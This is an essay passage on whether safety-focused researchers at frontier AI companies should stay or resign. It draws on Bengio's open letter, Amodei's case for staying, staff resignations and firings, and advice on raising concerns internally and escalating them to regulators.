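In October 2026 Bengio wrote an open letter to employees of the leading AI companies, urging those who truly put safety first to leave. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers of AI so that he could keep doing work he loved. He granted that employees' access to far more information and resources than the public has can be a real reason to stay. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model.

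Bengio also quotes Jacob Coxon, who described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues at Anthropic, who had accepted that the race would happen and were trying to make their own part of it safe. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. By leaving, he stopped contributing directly to more capable models.

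In his November essay, Amodei argues for staying. He says the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it and lead its competitors to become more careful too. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

Mowshowitz likes this effect but doubts that it outweighs the harm. To lead by example, Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without being ahead. His argument therefore gives employees a reason to make AI safer, but much less reason to make it more capable.

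The researcher's decision should depend heavily on what she works on. If she improves pretraining, her work adds to the danger directly, though a replacement might soon do the same. If she maintains the shutdown controls and nobody else understands them, leaving just before month 19 could be reckless. Bengio's advice also has a drawback if many people follow it, because a company that loses everyone who worries about safety will have fewer people to notice when something goes wrong. But she should not stay if the company mainly uses her reputation to reassure reviewers.

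Before leaving, she can object, preferably along with others. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included Pachocki and Kaplan, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Some employees have gone further: *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who publicly supported the bill while working there. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, important staff who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his warning.

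Speaking up may still be risky. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. The three deny leaking information to the press and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who do not know what could get them fired are less likely to report a danger.

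If the managers ignore her, she should take the evidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator who can check it. A dated test result and the name of the person who ignored it would be far more useful than a general warning. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026), which supports Bengio's letter, quotes an anonymous senior AI leader who says technology companies are sidelining their product-safety managers. The account is troubling, but readers cannot check it without knowing which companies it describes. If nobody with authority acts and the danger is serious, she may be justified in going public, but she should leave out technical details that would help someone else build or steal the system.

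Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning suggests that she should decide in month 1 what would make her resign, write it down and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. People can always find a reason to stay for one more model, especially if they own shares in the company. If one of her conditions is the company starting internal use without outside tests, she should help hand over the shutdown controls safely and leave by month 19.
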